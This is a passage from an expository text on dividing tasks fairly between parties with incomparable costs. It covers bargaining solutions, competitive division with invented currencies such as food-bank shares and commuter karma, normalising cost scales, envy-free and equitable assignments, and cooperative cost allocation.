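Shapley's proposal is more controversial with three or more parties, because smaller groups can also cooperate among themselves. In 1980, Alvin Roth and Wayne Shafer published examples in which the method seemed to go wrong. Robert Aumann defended it, and Hart describes the dispute in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*.

Bargaining in two rounds can give a different result from bargaining once. Suppose A and B first bargain only over x and z, while each still expects to do y. Nash's solution gives x to B and z to A, which saves A 6 hours and B 30 points. The new benchmark is 4 hours for A and 70 points for B, and they now bargain over all the tasks from there. If A did only y, A would save another hour and B another 20 points, and no other assignment would save them both anything. A therefore ends up with only y, but would have got y and z if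 they had bargained once.

Myerson (1977), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility*, calls the requirement that such rounds make no difference "composition". He combined it with three other conditions: the outcome must be efficient, both parties must gain something, and the rule must be unaffected by enough changes of scale to move any benchmark to zero. Every rule that meets all four equalises the parties' gains on some pair of scales. Equal gains satisfy composition because equal savings in the first round plus equal savings in the second make equal savings overall. But Myerson's conditions do not determine which savings count as equal. If A and B expect to renegotiate often, they have to fix an exchange rate or accept that the order in which they negotiate tasks affects who does what.

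### Counting the outcomes a party likes less

*Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, January 2026) proposes a common scale for two parties that needs only their rankings of the outcomes. A party's score for an outcome is the fraction of all possible outcomes that it likes no better than that one. The compromise is the outcome for which the lower of the two parties' scores is highest. Shapley's proof doesn't rule out this scale, because the scores depend on the list of outcomes and not just on the savings they produce.

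Their theory is for infinitely many outcomes, but for a short list we can count. Each party's score is the fraction of the eight assignments that are no better for that party. If A does y and z, A scores 5/8 and B scores 7/8. If A does only y, A scores 6/8 and B scores 5/8. The lower score is 5/8 in both cases, and it is smaller in every other assignment. These are again the two envy-free assignments. If we break the tie by the higher score, A does y and z.

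The method's weak point is deciding how much each outcome should count. Suppose we give the assignment in which A does only z a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 1. The lower of the two parties' scores is then 7/12 for that assignment, 6/12 if A does only y, and 5/12 if A does y and z, so the method picks the assignment in which A does only z. Echenique and Núñez prove that a suitable choice of weights can produce any Pareto-optimal outcome in which neither party gets its favourite. They present their scale as pragmatic, like judging a school-assignment system by how many pupils get their first or second choice, and do not claim to have settled the ethical question. For A and B, equal weights are a natural choice because the list is short and everyone can see what is on it.

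They also designed a procedure that reaches the compromise without a planner who knows the preferences. One party proposes a set of outcomes. The other either picks one of them or replies with a set at least as large, from which the first party must choose. For example, A could offer six assignments, leaving out the one where it does everything and the one where it does x and y. B's best choice among the six is to do only x, at a cost of 20 points. If B refuses, it has to offer at least six assignments, which must include one of A's three favourites. A would choose a favourite, and that would cost B 50 points or more. So B accepts, and A does y and z.

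A smaller offer would not help A. If A named five assignments or fewer, B could reply with the five that A likes least, and the best of those for A is the one where A does y and z. The size rule therefore leads A to make a generous first offer. The procedure works only for two parties, and Echenique and Núñez expect it to be difficult to extend to larger groups.

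## Pricing tasks in points that everyone must earn

Another way to avoid comparing A's hours with B's points is to price the tasks in an invented currency. Every party must earn the same amount, and each chooses the work that costs it least. We will call the currency credits, to avoid confusion with the points B uses to measure its costs.

The method assumes that the parties can split tasks, for example by taking turns at a recurring one. Suppose A and B must each earn 100 credits, so the prices of the three tasks must add up to 200. One set of prices that works is 100 for x, 75 for y and 25 for z.

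| Task | Price (credits) | What 100 credits of it cost A | What 100 credits of it cost B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 100 | 6 hours | 20 points |
| y | 75 | 4 hours | 66⅔ points |
| z | 25 | 4 hours | 120 points |

A's cost per credit is lowest on y and z, which are together worth exactly 100 credits. B's is lowest on x, which is also worth 100. Giving y and z to A and x to B meets both requirements and leaves no task unassigned, so this division is competitive.

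This method uses only each party's own trade-offs, so it passes the change-of-units test. The division is envy-free because each party could have chosen the other's bundle. B could have earned its 100 credits from y and z, but they would have cost it 80 points instead of 20. Half of every task also earns 100 credits, so no party bears more than its fair share.

No other division, even one that splits tasks, can help one party without hurting the other. Any bundle that a party prefers to its own must pay less than 100 credits, or the party would have chosen it. A bundle that it likes equally well cannot pay more than 100, or the party could do slightly less of it and still earn 100. A division that was better for one party and no worse for the other would therefore pay less than 200 in total, but the tasks always pay 200.

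### Three competitive divisions of the same tasks

Two other lists of prices also work.

| A does | B does | Prices of x, y, z | A's cost (hours) | B's cost (points) | Product of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z and 8/15 of y | x and 7/15 of y | 46.2, 115.4, 38.5 | 2.6 | 43.3 | 112.7 |
| y and z | x | 100, 75, 25 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| y, z and 1/6 of x | 5/6 of x | 120, 60, 20 | 5 | 16.7 | 83.3 |

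All three are envy-free and efficient, but A would work almost twice as long under the last as under the first. Under the last list of prices, all three tasks take A the same time per credit, so A is willing to do a sixth of x.

This does not happen with things that people want. If x, y and z were goods and the same numbers were their values, A would get x and B would get y and z. The product of their values would be 6 × 80 = 480, the highest of any division. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017) report in *Competitive division of a mixed manna* that, for goods with additive values, the competitive division maximises this product and each party's value is the same in all competitive divisions.

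They prove that for tasks, the competitive divisions are the critical points of the product of costs among the efficient divisions. If B starts with all the tasks and work moves to A, first z, then y, then x, the product of costs rises from 0 to 112.7, falls to 80, rises to 83.3 and falls back to 0. The competitive divisions are the two peaks and the valley between them. None of them has the highest or lowest product of all divisions. The lowest is 0, when one party does everything, and the highest is 480, when A does x and B does y and z, though both would be better off swapping.

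Dividing exemptions from tasks does not turn the tasks into ordinary goods, because nobody can use more than one exemption from the same task. Bogomolnaia and colleagues trace the difference between goods and tasks to this limit. If exemptions were ordinary goods, B would spend all 100 of its credits at the last list of prices on five exemptions from z, at 20 credits each, and this demand would drive up the price of z. Since B can use only one, it spends the other 80 credits on y and part of x, and the prices stay the same.

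The number of competitive divisions can grow quickly. With two parties it is at most 2m − 1 for m tasks, so three tasks allow up to five. With six parties and five tasks there can be 31. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which five parties each have a different task that they mind least and the sixth minds all five equally. In the most symmetrical division, the sixth party does a sixth of every task, so it does no better than if every task were split equally.

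### Choosing among them

Two parties almost always have an odd number of competitive divisions, so they can take the middle one. In our example, A then does y and z, B does x, and no task is split. Bogomolnaia and colleagues also suggest taking the efficient division with the highest product of costs, which here gives B part of y. Brânzei and Sandomirskiy (2019), in *Algorithms for Competitive Division of Chores*, mention letting the parties vote, but A and B rank the three divisions in opposite orders.

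Suppose we raise the price of any task that is left over and lower the price of any that is in demand. If all three tasks start at 66⅔ credits, A wants only z, B wants only x, and nobody does y. Raising the price of y and lowering the others leads to the first division in the table. The middle division is unstable under this process. If x pays 101 credits instead of 100, B no longer needs to do all of it, so the price of x rises further until A is willing to help. If x pays 99, part of y or z is left over, and the prices move the other way until B takes some of y.

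The choice can also jump when a party's costs change slightly. Suppose we always take the middle division. If A lowers its cost for x from 6 hours to 4.1, A still does y and z. If A lowers it again to 3.9, only the first division is left, so A's work falls from 4 hours to 2.6 and B's cost rises from 20 points to 43.3. Taking the highest product avoids this jump, but A's work then jumps from 3⅓ hours to 5 when B's cost for y drops below 22.5 points.

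Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that, with at least four parties and two tasks, any rule that always picks a single efficient and envy-free division, competitive or not, must sometimes jump when costs change slightly. They therefore prefer an egalitarian rule for tasks, which gives every party the same percentage of what doing all the tasks would cost it and does not jump.

Reducing the work can leave someone worse off. Suppose that two tasks cost one party 1 and 4, and cost the other 4 and 1. Each does its easier task, at a cost of 1. Now the first party's task shrinks to a ninth of its size. Doing all the work would then cost the second party 13/9, so its fair share is half of that, 13/18, and it can do at most 13/18 of its own task. The first party has to do the remaining 5/18 of the second party's task, which costs it 10/9, more than it bore before. With two or more tasks, every efficient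 rule that picks one division and guarantees fair shares will sometimes leave a party worse off when a task shrinks.

Some competitive divisions are hard to defend. *Dividing Bads is Harder than Dividing Goods* (Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2020) describes two parties and two tasks, where each party finds a different task easy and hates the other. Suppose the easy task costs a party 1 and the hated task costs it 100. The obvious division, in which each party does its easy task, is competitive. But so is one in which the first party also does 49.5% of the task it hates, which raises its cost to 50.5 and leaves the other party with a cost of about 0.5. At the prices that support this division, the task the first party hates is worth 198 of the 200 credits, so the first party cannot earn its 100 credits without doing some of it.

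### Computing the prices

Computers can find the competitive division of goods quickly, even for long lists. Finding an exact competitive division of tasks is CLS-complete, as two papers independently proved in November 2026: *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and *The Complexity of Computing a Competitive Equilibrium in Fisher Markets with Chores* (Kroer, Mehta and Nan, 2026). Problems in the class CLS always have a solution, and repeated small improvements will reach one, though possibly only after an enormous number of steps. A fast method for finding exact competitive divisions of tasks could be used to solve every problem in CLS quickly, which Liu and colleagues consider unlikely. Both proofs use parties that must earn very different amounts, so neither covers the case where everyone must earn the same.

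This difficulty need not affect a household. Kroer and colleagues give a fast method that always works for two parties. It also works for more parties when two features of the tasks, such as length and difficulty, explain everyone's costs. Brânzei and Sandomirskiy give a method that finds all the competitive divisions, so that we can choose among them. The number of steps grows at most as the sixth power of the number of tasks with three parties, and at most as the thirteenth power with five. They also round the result to whole tasks, so that each party is within its fair share after dropping one task. For larger groups, other methods get close to a competitive division in a reasonable time.

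It is harder to avoid the bad cases. Chaudhury and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find out whether any competitive division spares every party the tasks it hates, even if everyone must earn the same amount. (No fast method is known for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.)

### What an equal requirement assumes

Requiring equal earnings implicitly compares the parties' costs. In the middle division, A's 4 hours and B's 20 points both earn 100 credits. If we count these as equal burdens, an hour is worth 5 points, and at that rate the division has the lowest total cost. Each of the other two divisions also has the lowest total cost at its own rate, 16⅔ and 3⅓ points an hour respectively.

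This follows from a test that Bogomolnaia and colleagues give for competitive divisions. We rescale the costs so that every party bears the same total, then check that each task goes to a party with the lowest rescaled cost for it. Shapley's requirement that an outcome be both efficient and equitable in some units has the same form, with "no tasks" as the benchmark. The method therefore assumes that the parties bear equal burdens and finds an exchange rate to match. Like the rate implied by Nash's solution, this rate is not evidence that their burdens are equal, and here three different rates fit the same tasks.

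A worker with a bad back, who needs an hour to carry a box that the other worker carries in 5 minutes, has the strongest reason to object to this method. If there are two identical boxes worth 100 credits each, and both workers must earn 100 credits, each carries one. The prices reflect how hard a worker finds one task compared with another, and this worker finds the two boxes equally hard. The method does allow that worker's requirement to be lowered, which would help. Brânzei and Sandomirskiy interpret the requirement as each party's duty, so a half-time worker has to earn half as much. But someone has to decide what each party's duty is, and the prices don't help with that.

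### Shares for food banks

Feeding America, which distributes donated food to food banks across the United States, has used an artificial currency since 2005. Before then, it gave each food bank an equal weight of food per needy client, according to a summary on the blog Market Designer. But only about a tenth of a food bank's supplies came this way, and Feeding America knew little about the rest. A bank with plenty of local donations might need quite different food from a bank with few.

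The new Choice System instead gives food banks an equal number of "shares" per client. Conversable Economist's *how food banks use markets* (2017) reports that the need formula stayed the same and that food banks bid their shares in sealed-bid auctions, held twice every weekday. Food banks want most of the food, so they mostly spend shares rather than earn them. But according to FEE, a free-market think tank, some loads have negative prices, so a food bank earns shares by accepting food that others don't want. Taking such a load is a task, and the auction determines how many shares a food bank earns for it.

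Prendergast (2016), who helped design the system, found in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* that the food banks chose very different food from what they had received before. Much of the gain came from some banks taking more food and others taking better food. Food donations also rose by roughly 100 million pounds around the time of the change, though the timing alone does not prove that the auctions caused the rise. Altmann used the bids to estimate how the banks' needs differed and changed over time, and concluded that the system was worth as much to them as 17.1% more food.

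Some directors feared that a market would favour privileged food banks over needy ones. One of them, John Arnold, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." The designers partly addressed this concern in how they hand out the currency. KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025) reports that food banks in poorer areas get more shares and that smaller ones can borrow.

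The system works without anyone comparing how much good a truckload of pasta does in different cities, but someone must still decide how many shares each client counts for. Equal shares per client treat all clients as equally needy. A food bank whose clients are worse off, or which gets few local donations, can reasonably ask for more shares.

### Karma for congested roads

Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues (2022), in *CARMA*, designed a currency called karma for the morning commute. A road has a congestion-free fast lane and a slow lane. Commuters start with equal amounts of karma and use it to bid for the fast lane. At the end of each day, the system shares out the karma that the winners spent. Nobody can buy or sell karma, so a rich commuter has no advantage. Commuters gain it by leaving the fast lane to others.

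This works only because people commute again and again. On a single day, leftover karma would be worthless, so everyone would bid all they had. Over many days, someone with a flexible morning has a reason to save karma for a morning when being late would matter.

In their model, every type of commuter has a lower average travel cost than with no policy, and access to the fast lane does not depend on income. In simulations, karma reduced congestion almost as much as the best possible toll. Real people may bid less cleverly, so Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, tested a simple version on workers recruited online. The experiment repeatedly paired them at random, and each pair bid for a resource that they needed more urgently in some rounds than in others. Almost everyone did better than under random allocation, although many did not bid as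 theory recommends. Those whose bids were off by as much as three or four units on average still gained.

The 2022 model treats urgency as comparable only between commuters of the same type. To compare different types, it divides each commuter's urgency on a given day by that commuter's long-run average. Suppose one commuter's urgency is 1 on ordinary days and 3 on important ones, and another's is 10 and 30, with both kinds of day equally common. After the division both have 0.5 and 1.5, so the model treats them alike. This is right if the second commuter uses larger numbers for the same stakes. But a single parent who risks losing a job by being late may have ten times as much at stake every morning, yet gets no more karma than anyone else.

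Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) accept this consequence in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*. They show that in many settings karma leads to the outcome with the highest product of long-run benefits, and they defend this standard as the right one when we cannot compare people's urgency. So karma has the same strength and weakness as Nash's solution, which gave no extra charging capacity to a car whose driver reported costs three times as high.

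### Babysitting by the half-hour

In the late 1950s, parents in Washington, D.C., founded the Capitol Hill Babysitting Cooperative to look after each other's children. As the group grew, members began using paper scrip to track who owed what. According to Distillations' *Greenbacks, Chits, and Scrip*, one piece paid for 30 minutes of babysitting. Some families hoarded their scrip, so fewer families went out and it became harder for the others to earn any.

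*Monetary Theory and the Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op Crisis* (1977), by former members Sweeney and Sweeney, describes the opposite problem. A passage reproduced in kitchen table math's *boom and bust* (2011) explains that the co-op had issued too much scrip. Because the rules fixed the price of sitting at one piece per half-hour, the price couldn't rise, and there were too few sitters. Few members blamed the currency. Most believed that others were not doing their part, so the shortage seemed unfair to them.

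The co-op uses the simplest possible rule, an hour for an hour. This treats an hour of babysitting as the same burden for every family, on every evening and with any number of children. A family with little free time might object that an hour is a greater burden for them. An unpopular evening also earns no more than a popular one, so the co-op may find no sitters for it, just as neither A nor B would do y when all three tasks earned the same.

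## Putting everyone's costs on a normalised scale

Prices are one way to compare A's hours with B's points. A simpler way is to express the cost of each bundle as a percentage of what all the tasks would cost the party doing it. Tasks x, y and z then cost A 60%, 30% and 10%, and cost B 20%, 50% and 30%. Rescaling every party's costs by a fixed formula like this is called normalisation. The percentages do not depend on the units, so any rule we apply to them passes the change-of-units test, including the rules that failed it before.

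| A does | A's cost | B's cost | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| z | 10% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| y | 30% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| y, z | 40% | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| x, y, z | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Both the total-cost rule and the largest-burden rule now give y and z to A and x to B. Using percentages has the same effect as declaring that A's 10 hours equal B's 100 points, which makes an hour worth 10 points. So normalising does set an exchange rate, and the list of tasks determines it.

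### Three recipes that can disagree

Most research on dividing tasks sets each party's total cost to 1, as we just did. Another common method sets each party's worst outcome at 1 and its best at 0. The two methods give the same result for A and B, because the worst outcome for each is doing every task and the best is doing none.

The recipes give different scales when some assignments are impossible. Suppose A has only 8 hours free, so it can't do both x and y. A's worst possible outcome is now x and z, at 7 hours, and B's best is x alone, at 20 points. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) uses a third version, a scale that covers only the Pareto-optimal outcomes. On that scale A's worst outcome is y and z, at 4 hours. The table gives the larger of the two parties' costs on each scale.

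| Scale | A does y, z | A does y | A does z | Largest-burden rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks together cost 1 | 40% | 50% | 70% | y, z |
| Worst possible outcome 1, best 0 | 57% | 43% | 62.5% | y |
| Worst Pareto-optimal outcome 1, best 0 | 100% | 75% | 62.5% | z |

The parties' preferences are the same in all three rows.

Another approach rescales each party's costs to have the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Over the original eight assignments, the square root of the variance is about 3.4 hours for A and 30.8 points for B, so an hour counts as about 9.1 points. This is close to the 10 points we got from the totals, but the calculation uses every outcome instead of only the two extremes.

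### The egalitarian rule

Equitability, the requirement that all parties bear the same cost, is undefined when A's costs are in hours and B's are in points. With percentages, it requires each party to bear the same fraction of its own total cost. None of the eight assignments achieves this. If the tasks can be split, A can do z and three quarters of y, at a cost of 10% + 22.5% = 32.5%, while B does x and the other quarter of y, at a cost of 20% + 12.5% = 32.5%. A then bears 3.25 hours and B bears 32.5 points.

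The idea goes back to Pazner and Schmeidler (1978), in *Egalitarian Equivalent Allocations*. Each party finds its bundle exactly as bad as doing 32.5% of every task, and it can check this without looking at the other's costs. The egalitarian rule picks the efficient division with this property. (It is also what the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gave with lots, when each party's fallback was to do everything.)

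For tasks, the rule always gives a single percentage that every party bears. In the division whose highest percentage is as low as possible, no party can bear less than that percentage, because the others could then each hand it a sliver of work and lower the highest percentage further. This argument fails for things people want. If one person wants only the first of two items and two people want only the second, the first person gets 100% of their total and the other two can't both get more than 50%.

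Bogomolnaia and colleagues prefer the egalitarian rule to competitive division for tasks because it gives a single answer that changes continuously with the costs. Lowering A's cost for x from 4.1 hours to 3.9 cuts A's work by more than an hour in the middle competitive division, but only from 2.99 hours to 2.96 under the egalitarian rule. Every party also bears strictly less than its fair share under the egalitarian rule, unless splitting every task equally is already efficient. When five parties each have a different easy task and a sixth minds all five tasks equally, the most symmetrical competitive division leaves the sixth with its full fair share. If the other five mind each remaining task three times as much as their easy one, the egalitarian rule gives the sixth only 1/14 of everything.

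The price of avoiding jumps is that, with four or more parties, the egalitarian rule sometimes leaves one party envying another.

The rule also depends on what parties think of tasks they never do. Suppose B's cost for z were 110 points instead of 30. B would still not do any of z. But all three tasks would now cost B 180 points, so B's work would look lighter as a percentage. A would do z and only half of y, and both would bear 25%. B's cost rises from 32.5 points to 45 because it hates a task that A does anyway. Competitive divisions do not change in this way, as long as B would still not choose z at the going prices. (Parties could exploit this when they report their costs.)

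### What one extra task can do

In the earlier example with whole tasks, A does y and z and B does x. We now add a fourth task, w, which would cost A 90 hours and B 1 point. (The letter w no longer stands for an exchange rate.) B should obviously do w, and we might expect the other assignments to stay the same.

Adding task w raises A's total from 10 hours to 100 and B's from 100 points to 101. Task x therefore falls from 60% of A's total to 6%, but stays at about 20% of B's. If B does x and w, it bears 20.8% of its total. If A does x, y and z and B does only w, A bears 10% and B bears 1%, so the largest-burden rule moves x to A. Adding w, which costs B only 1 point, has therefore increased A's work from 4 hours to 10 and reduced B's cost from 20 points to 1.

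The total-cost rule makes the same switch on these percentages. Scaling costs to equal variance doesn't prevent it either, because the value of an hour falls from about 9.1 points to 0.7. Nash's solution also switches if each party's fallback is to do everything, since the product of savings is 96 × 80 = 7,680 if B does x and 90 × 100 = 9,000 if A does x. The division in which A does y and z and B does x and w is still competitive, but it is not the only competitive division.

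B would do w in any sensible assignment, so it is hard to defend the switch by treating x as compensation to B for sparing A 90 hours. If the planner had left w off the list because B always does it, A would have 4 hours of work.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) distinguishes two versions of the rule that adds up 0–1 scores. One takes the best and worst outcomes from the menu, meaning what is possible today, and the other takes them from everything that could happen in the setting. The second version prevents the reversal, because adding a task to the menu doesn't change the scale if the task was already in the setting. But if the setting includes w, A's total is 100 hours even on days when w does not come up. On those days both rules would give x, y and z to A, and B would do nothing.

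If planners reset the scale for every choice, the results can also form a cycle. When there are only two options, the 0–1 recipe gives each party 0 for the option it prefers and 1 for the other, so adding up the scores is the same as counting votes. Suppose three parties rank three options as P, Q, R; Q, R, P; and R, P, Q. Compared two at a time, P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each by two to one. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) show that every recipe of this type can produce cycles if it uses only the current options. They suggest setting the scale across all the choices that might come up, weighted by how likely each is. For chores, someone would have to estimate how often w turns up.

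### When every task is hard for one party

The two workers with the identical boxes each put a box at 50% of their total cost, although a box takes one of them 5 minutes and the other, who has a bad back, an hour. One box each is therefore equitable, and the largest-burden rule selects it. Under the total-cost rule all divisions tie, because the percentages always add up to 100%. Giving both boxes to the injured worker, who would need two hours, ranks the same as giving both to the healthy one, who would need ten minutes.

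Normalising removes any factor that multiplies all of one party's costs, even when the factor comes from an injury, as it does here, rather than from a choice of units.

Bhaskar and colleagues call normalisation "crucial" for equitability when items can't be split. In their example, one person values each of two items at 10, and the other values each at 1. If each gets an item, the first person has ten times as much value as the second, and no lottery over nearly equitable divisions can even this out. After normalising, each has 50% of their own total value. If the tenfold difference was real, the normalised values no longer show it.

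### The case for normalising, and the reply

Many economists are interested in these recipes because of a theorem Harsanyi proved in 1955. If the parties and the planner all choose consistently between lotteries, and the planner is indifferent whenever every party is, then the planner must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Relative utilitarianism fixes them by setting each party's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, then adding up the utilities.

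Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive this rule from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. Their main change is to let the collective ranking reflect how strong people's preferences are, which independence of irrelevant alternatives prevents. They argue that we have to give up that condition if comparisons between people are to rest on people's own preferences.

Peitler and Schlag repeat an example by the economist David Pearce that makes this persuasive. Four of five children prefer P to Q because they get 1,001 toys under P and 1,000 under Q. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only Q would cure. A planner who sees only how each child ranks P and Q would choose P. Also asking each of the four to compare the extra toy with dying would show how little they have at stake.

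The example works because we already believe that dying is about equally bad for each child. Peitler and Schlag's proof depends on a similar belief. It uses outcomes that are best for one person and worst for everyone else, and shows that an impartial planner must be indifferent between them. With two parties and a list of tasks, these outcomes are "A does everything" and "B does everything". For the two workers, this means one works for ten minutes or the other works for two hours, and most people would not be indifferent between those.

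Karni and Weymark (2024) derive relative utilitarianism by adding a different impartiality condition to Harsanyi's conditions. It covers cases where two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and nobody else cares. Again, it is hard to decide when two people's preferences are equally strong.

Another argument is that normalising gives everyone an equal say, however large the numbers they report. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, compares it to giving each voter one vote. But there are several ways to give people an equal say, as Sen pointed out in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). He called it "dubious" to argue that the 0–1 recipe is fair because it treats everyone symmetrically. Setting the worst outcome at 0 and making the utilities of all outcomes add up to 1 is just as symmetrical.

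Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that equal variance is the best way to normalise. They mainly study how to act when we are unsure which moral theory is right, which raises the same problem because each theory has its own units. They formally define "equal say" in two ways. Reasonable assumptions lead to equal variance under both definitions, but to equal range under only one. In an online post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a collaborator wrote that the work had in a sense failed because no method was clearly the best.

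Which party a normalisation method favours can affect decisions in practice, and the method does not always disadvantage the weaker party. Peitler and Schlag imagine a seller who charges students $20 and adults $35, or $30 to both if the law forbids different prices. A ban would cut the students' gain from buying from $10,000 to $2,500 and raise the adults' gain from $61,250 to $80,000, so it looks worthwhile in money terms. As a fraction of what each group could gain at a price of zero, the students' gain falls from 25% to 6% and the adults' rises from 25% to 33%. If the groups are the same size, the normalised total falls. Normalising gives each dollar of the students' gain more weight because they had less to gain in the first place, which may or may not be a good reason.

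I think normalising is best treated as one of List's conventions, a decision to count certain situations as equal for everyone. People can argue about whether doing everything would be equally bad for A and for B. That claim is reasonable for two flatmates in similar health who score their chores in points, but unreasonable for the two workers.

### Envy-free and equitable at once

Once the parties have accepted a common total, they may want an assignment that is both equitable and envy-free. When tasks cannot be split, both standards need relaxing. An assignment is equitable up to one task if each party, after dropping some task, bears no more than any other party does. With costs expressed as percentages, five of our eight assignments qualify. These can still be wasteful. One of them gives A task x, at 60%, and B the other two tasks, at 80%, although both would bear less if they swapped.

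Three of the five are also envy-free up to one task: A does y, A does y and z, or A does x and z. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, for two parties with equal totals, some assignment always meets both standards, and they give a fast way to find one. At each step, the party with the lower cost so far takes the task for which its own cost minus the other party's is lowest. If A starts with z, B takes x, and A then takes y because its cost so far is 10% and B's is 20%.

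The equitability condition holds once the last task the worse-off party took is dropped, because that party was no worse off than the other before taking it. The envy condition also requires equal totals, which ensure that each party's bundle costs it no more than it would cost the other party. A party whose percentage is close to the other's is therefore also nearly free of envy. Without equal totals, even deciding whether a suitable assignment exists is NP-hard for two parties.

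The stricter "up to any task" versions can't always be combined, even for two parties with equal totals, though for goods they can. In our example, only the assignment where A does just y meets both. When A does y and z, dropping z still leaves it with 30% against B's 20%. With three or more parties, it's possible that no assignment meets even the weaker pair of standards.

Costs don't need normalising when each party either minds a task, at a cost of 1, or doesn't mind it at all. Hosseini and colleagues show that both "up to any task" standards can then be met for any number of parties. The weaker pair of standards can be met by giving each task to someone who doesn't mind it, if there is one, and dividing the rest evenly. Using these costs assumes that minding a task is equally bad for everyone.

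If the tasks recur, A and B can get closer to equality by taking turns. Suppose A does y and z one week and only y the next. Over the two weeks, A and B each average 35%, and nobody envies anyone in either week.

### How much fairness adds to the total

The assignment with the lowest total cost may be unfair, so requiring fairness can raise the total. The price of fairness is the worst-case ratio of the lowest total cost of a fair assignment to the lowest total cost of any assignment. Sun and colleagues calculate it for tasks that cannot be split, with each party's costs for all the tasks scaled to add up to 1. For two parties, the price is 5/4 for envy-freeness up to one task and 2 for envy-freeness up to any task. For three or more parties, neither price has an upper limit.

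The ratio of the fair total to the cheapest total can be enormous just because the cheapest total is close to zero. Li, Sun and Xing (2024), in *A Fair Allocation is Approximately Optimal for Indivisible Chores*, therefore look at the difference between the two. Meeting either "up to one task" standard adds at most 1, the cost to one party of doing all the tasks, to the total. This limit is useful for large groups because the total can be as high as n with n parties. Equitability up to any task, however, can add almost n.

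In a small case based on their construction, the first task costs A 100 and B 1, the second costs A 1 and B 100, and the third costs each of them 2. If each does its easy task and A also does the third, the total is 4. This assignment is not equitable up to any task, because A bears 3 and B bears 1, and A would still bear 2 without its easy task. The only assignments that meet the standard make each party do the task that costs it 100, for a total of 202, so I would not use this standard for chores.

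All these limits are in units of each party's own total, and they do not carry over to hours. In the box example, the only assignment that is envy-free up to one task is one box each, which takes 65 minutes of work in total. The assignment with the least total work takes 10 minutes, so the fair one takes 6.5 times as long, although the limit for two parties on the normalised scale is 5/4. If the injured worker needed ten hours per box, it would take 60.5 times as long.

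Aziz found a result that does carry over. Suppose an assignment's normalised total is at most 5/4 of the lowest possible total. No other assignment can then cut both parties' costs by more than a fifth, because that would bring the total below the lowest possible. This compares each party's costs only with its own, so it holds in any units. Two parties can therefore always find an assignment that is envy-free up to one task and that no alternative improves on by more than a fifth for both of them. For the workers, this means one box each, but the guarantee doesn't address the hour that the injured worker spends on the stairs.

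Normalising is unnecessary when the parties' figures already measure the same thing. In *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource*, Nicosia, Pacifici and Pferschy (2015) study two users who share a resource such as bandwidth, where each user's benefit is the amount they use. If no single request takes more than a tenth of the capacity, making the worse-off user as well off as possible reduces total use by at most a tenth. Because this loss is measured in actual bandwidth, the operator can decide whether it is acceptable.

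## Using money as the common measure

Suppose A and B each name the lowest payment they would accept for each task. A asks $60 for x, $30 for y and $10 for z, and B asks $20, $50 and $30. Each task goes to the party that asks less for it, so A does y and z, at a cost of $40, and B does x, at a cost of $20. B then pays A $10 so that each bears a cost of $30.

These prices make one of A's hours worth ten of B's points, the same rate the percentages gave. But money also lets the parties decide who does the work separately from who bears the cost. The total-cost rule picks the assignment, and payments can then split the $60 however the parties choose. This assumes what economists call transferable utility, meaning that a dollar hurts the payer exactly as much as it helps the recipient.

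Payments can help where requiring envy-freeness led to a bad assignment. Suppose a minute of work costs each of the two workers with the boxes $1. If the healthy worker carries both boxes, which takes 10 minutes, and the injured worker pays the healthy one $5, each bears a cost of $5. Without payments, the only envy-free assignment kept the injured worker on the stairs for an hour.

### What a group could do without the others

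With transferable utility, we can describe what any group can achieve by the lowest total cost at which its members could do the job without anyone else. Otherwise, we would have to list every combination of costs the members could end up with, and perhaps find exchange rates between those costs, as Shapley did in 1969. Cooperative game theory, which studies groups that can make binding agreements, starts from these lowest total costs. Let c(S) be the lowest total cost for a group S, and yᵢ the amount party i pays.

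In *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982) work through a made-up case of three towns that need water, here called West, Middle and East. West and East lie on either side of Middle, so they save nothing by building together without Middle.

| Who builds together | Cost per year ($ million) |
|---|---|
| West alone | 6.5 |
| Middle alone | 4.2 |
| East alone | 1.5 |
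| West and Middle | 10.3 |
| Middle and East | 5.3 |
| West and East | 8.0 |
| All three | 10.6 |

Building one system for all three towns costs $10.6 million, $1.6 million less than building three separate ones. If the towns divide the cost by population, West pays $7.07 million, more than the $6.5 million it would pay alone.

The core is the set of divisions in which no group pays more than it would on its own, so the yᵢ of the members of any group S add up to at most c(S). Because the total is fixed, this also means every group pays at least the extra cost of including it. West and Middle could build for 10.3 on their own, so East must pay at least the remaining 0.3. In the core, West pays between 5.3 and 6.5, Middle between 2.6 and 4.2, and East between 0.3 and 1.5. Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, finds the same test in the early accounts of the Tennessee Valley Authority, whose planners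 had to divide the cost of dams among navigation, flood control and power.

The core usually contains many divisions, but it can be empty. In one of Young's examples, three parties would each pay 6 alone, any two would pay 7 together, and all three would pay 11. A division in the core would charge no pair more than 7, so the three pairs' payments would add up to at most 21. That sum counts each party twice, so the three parties would pay at most 10.5 in total, which is less than 11.

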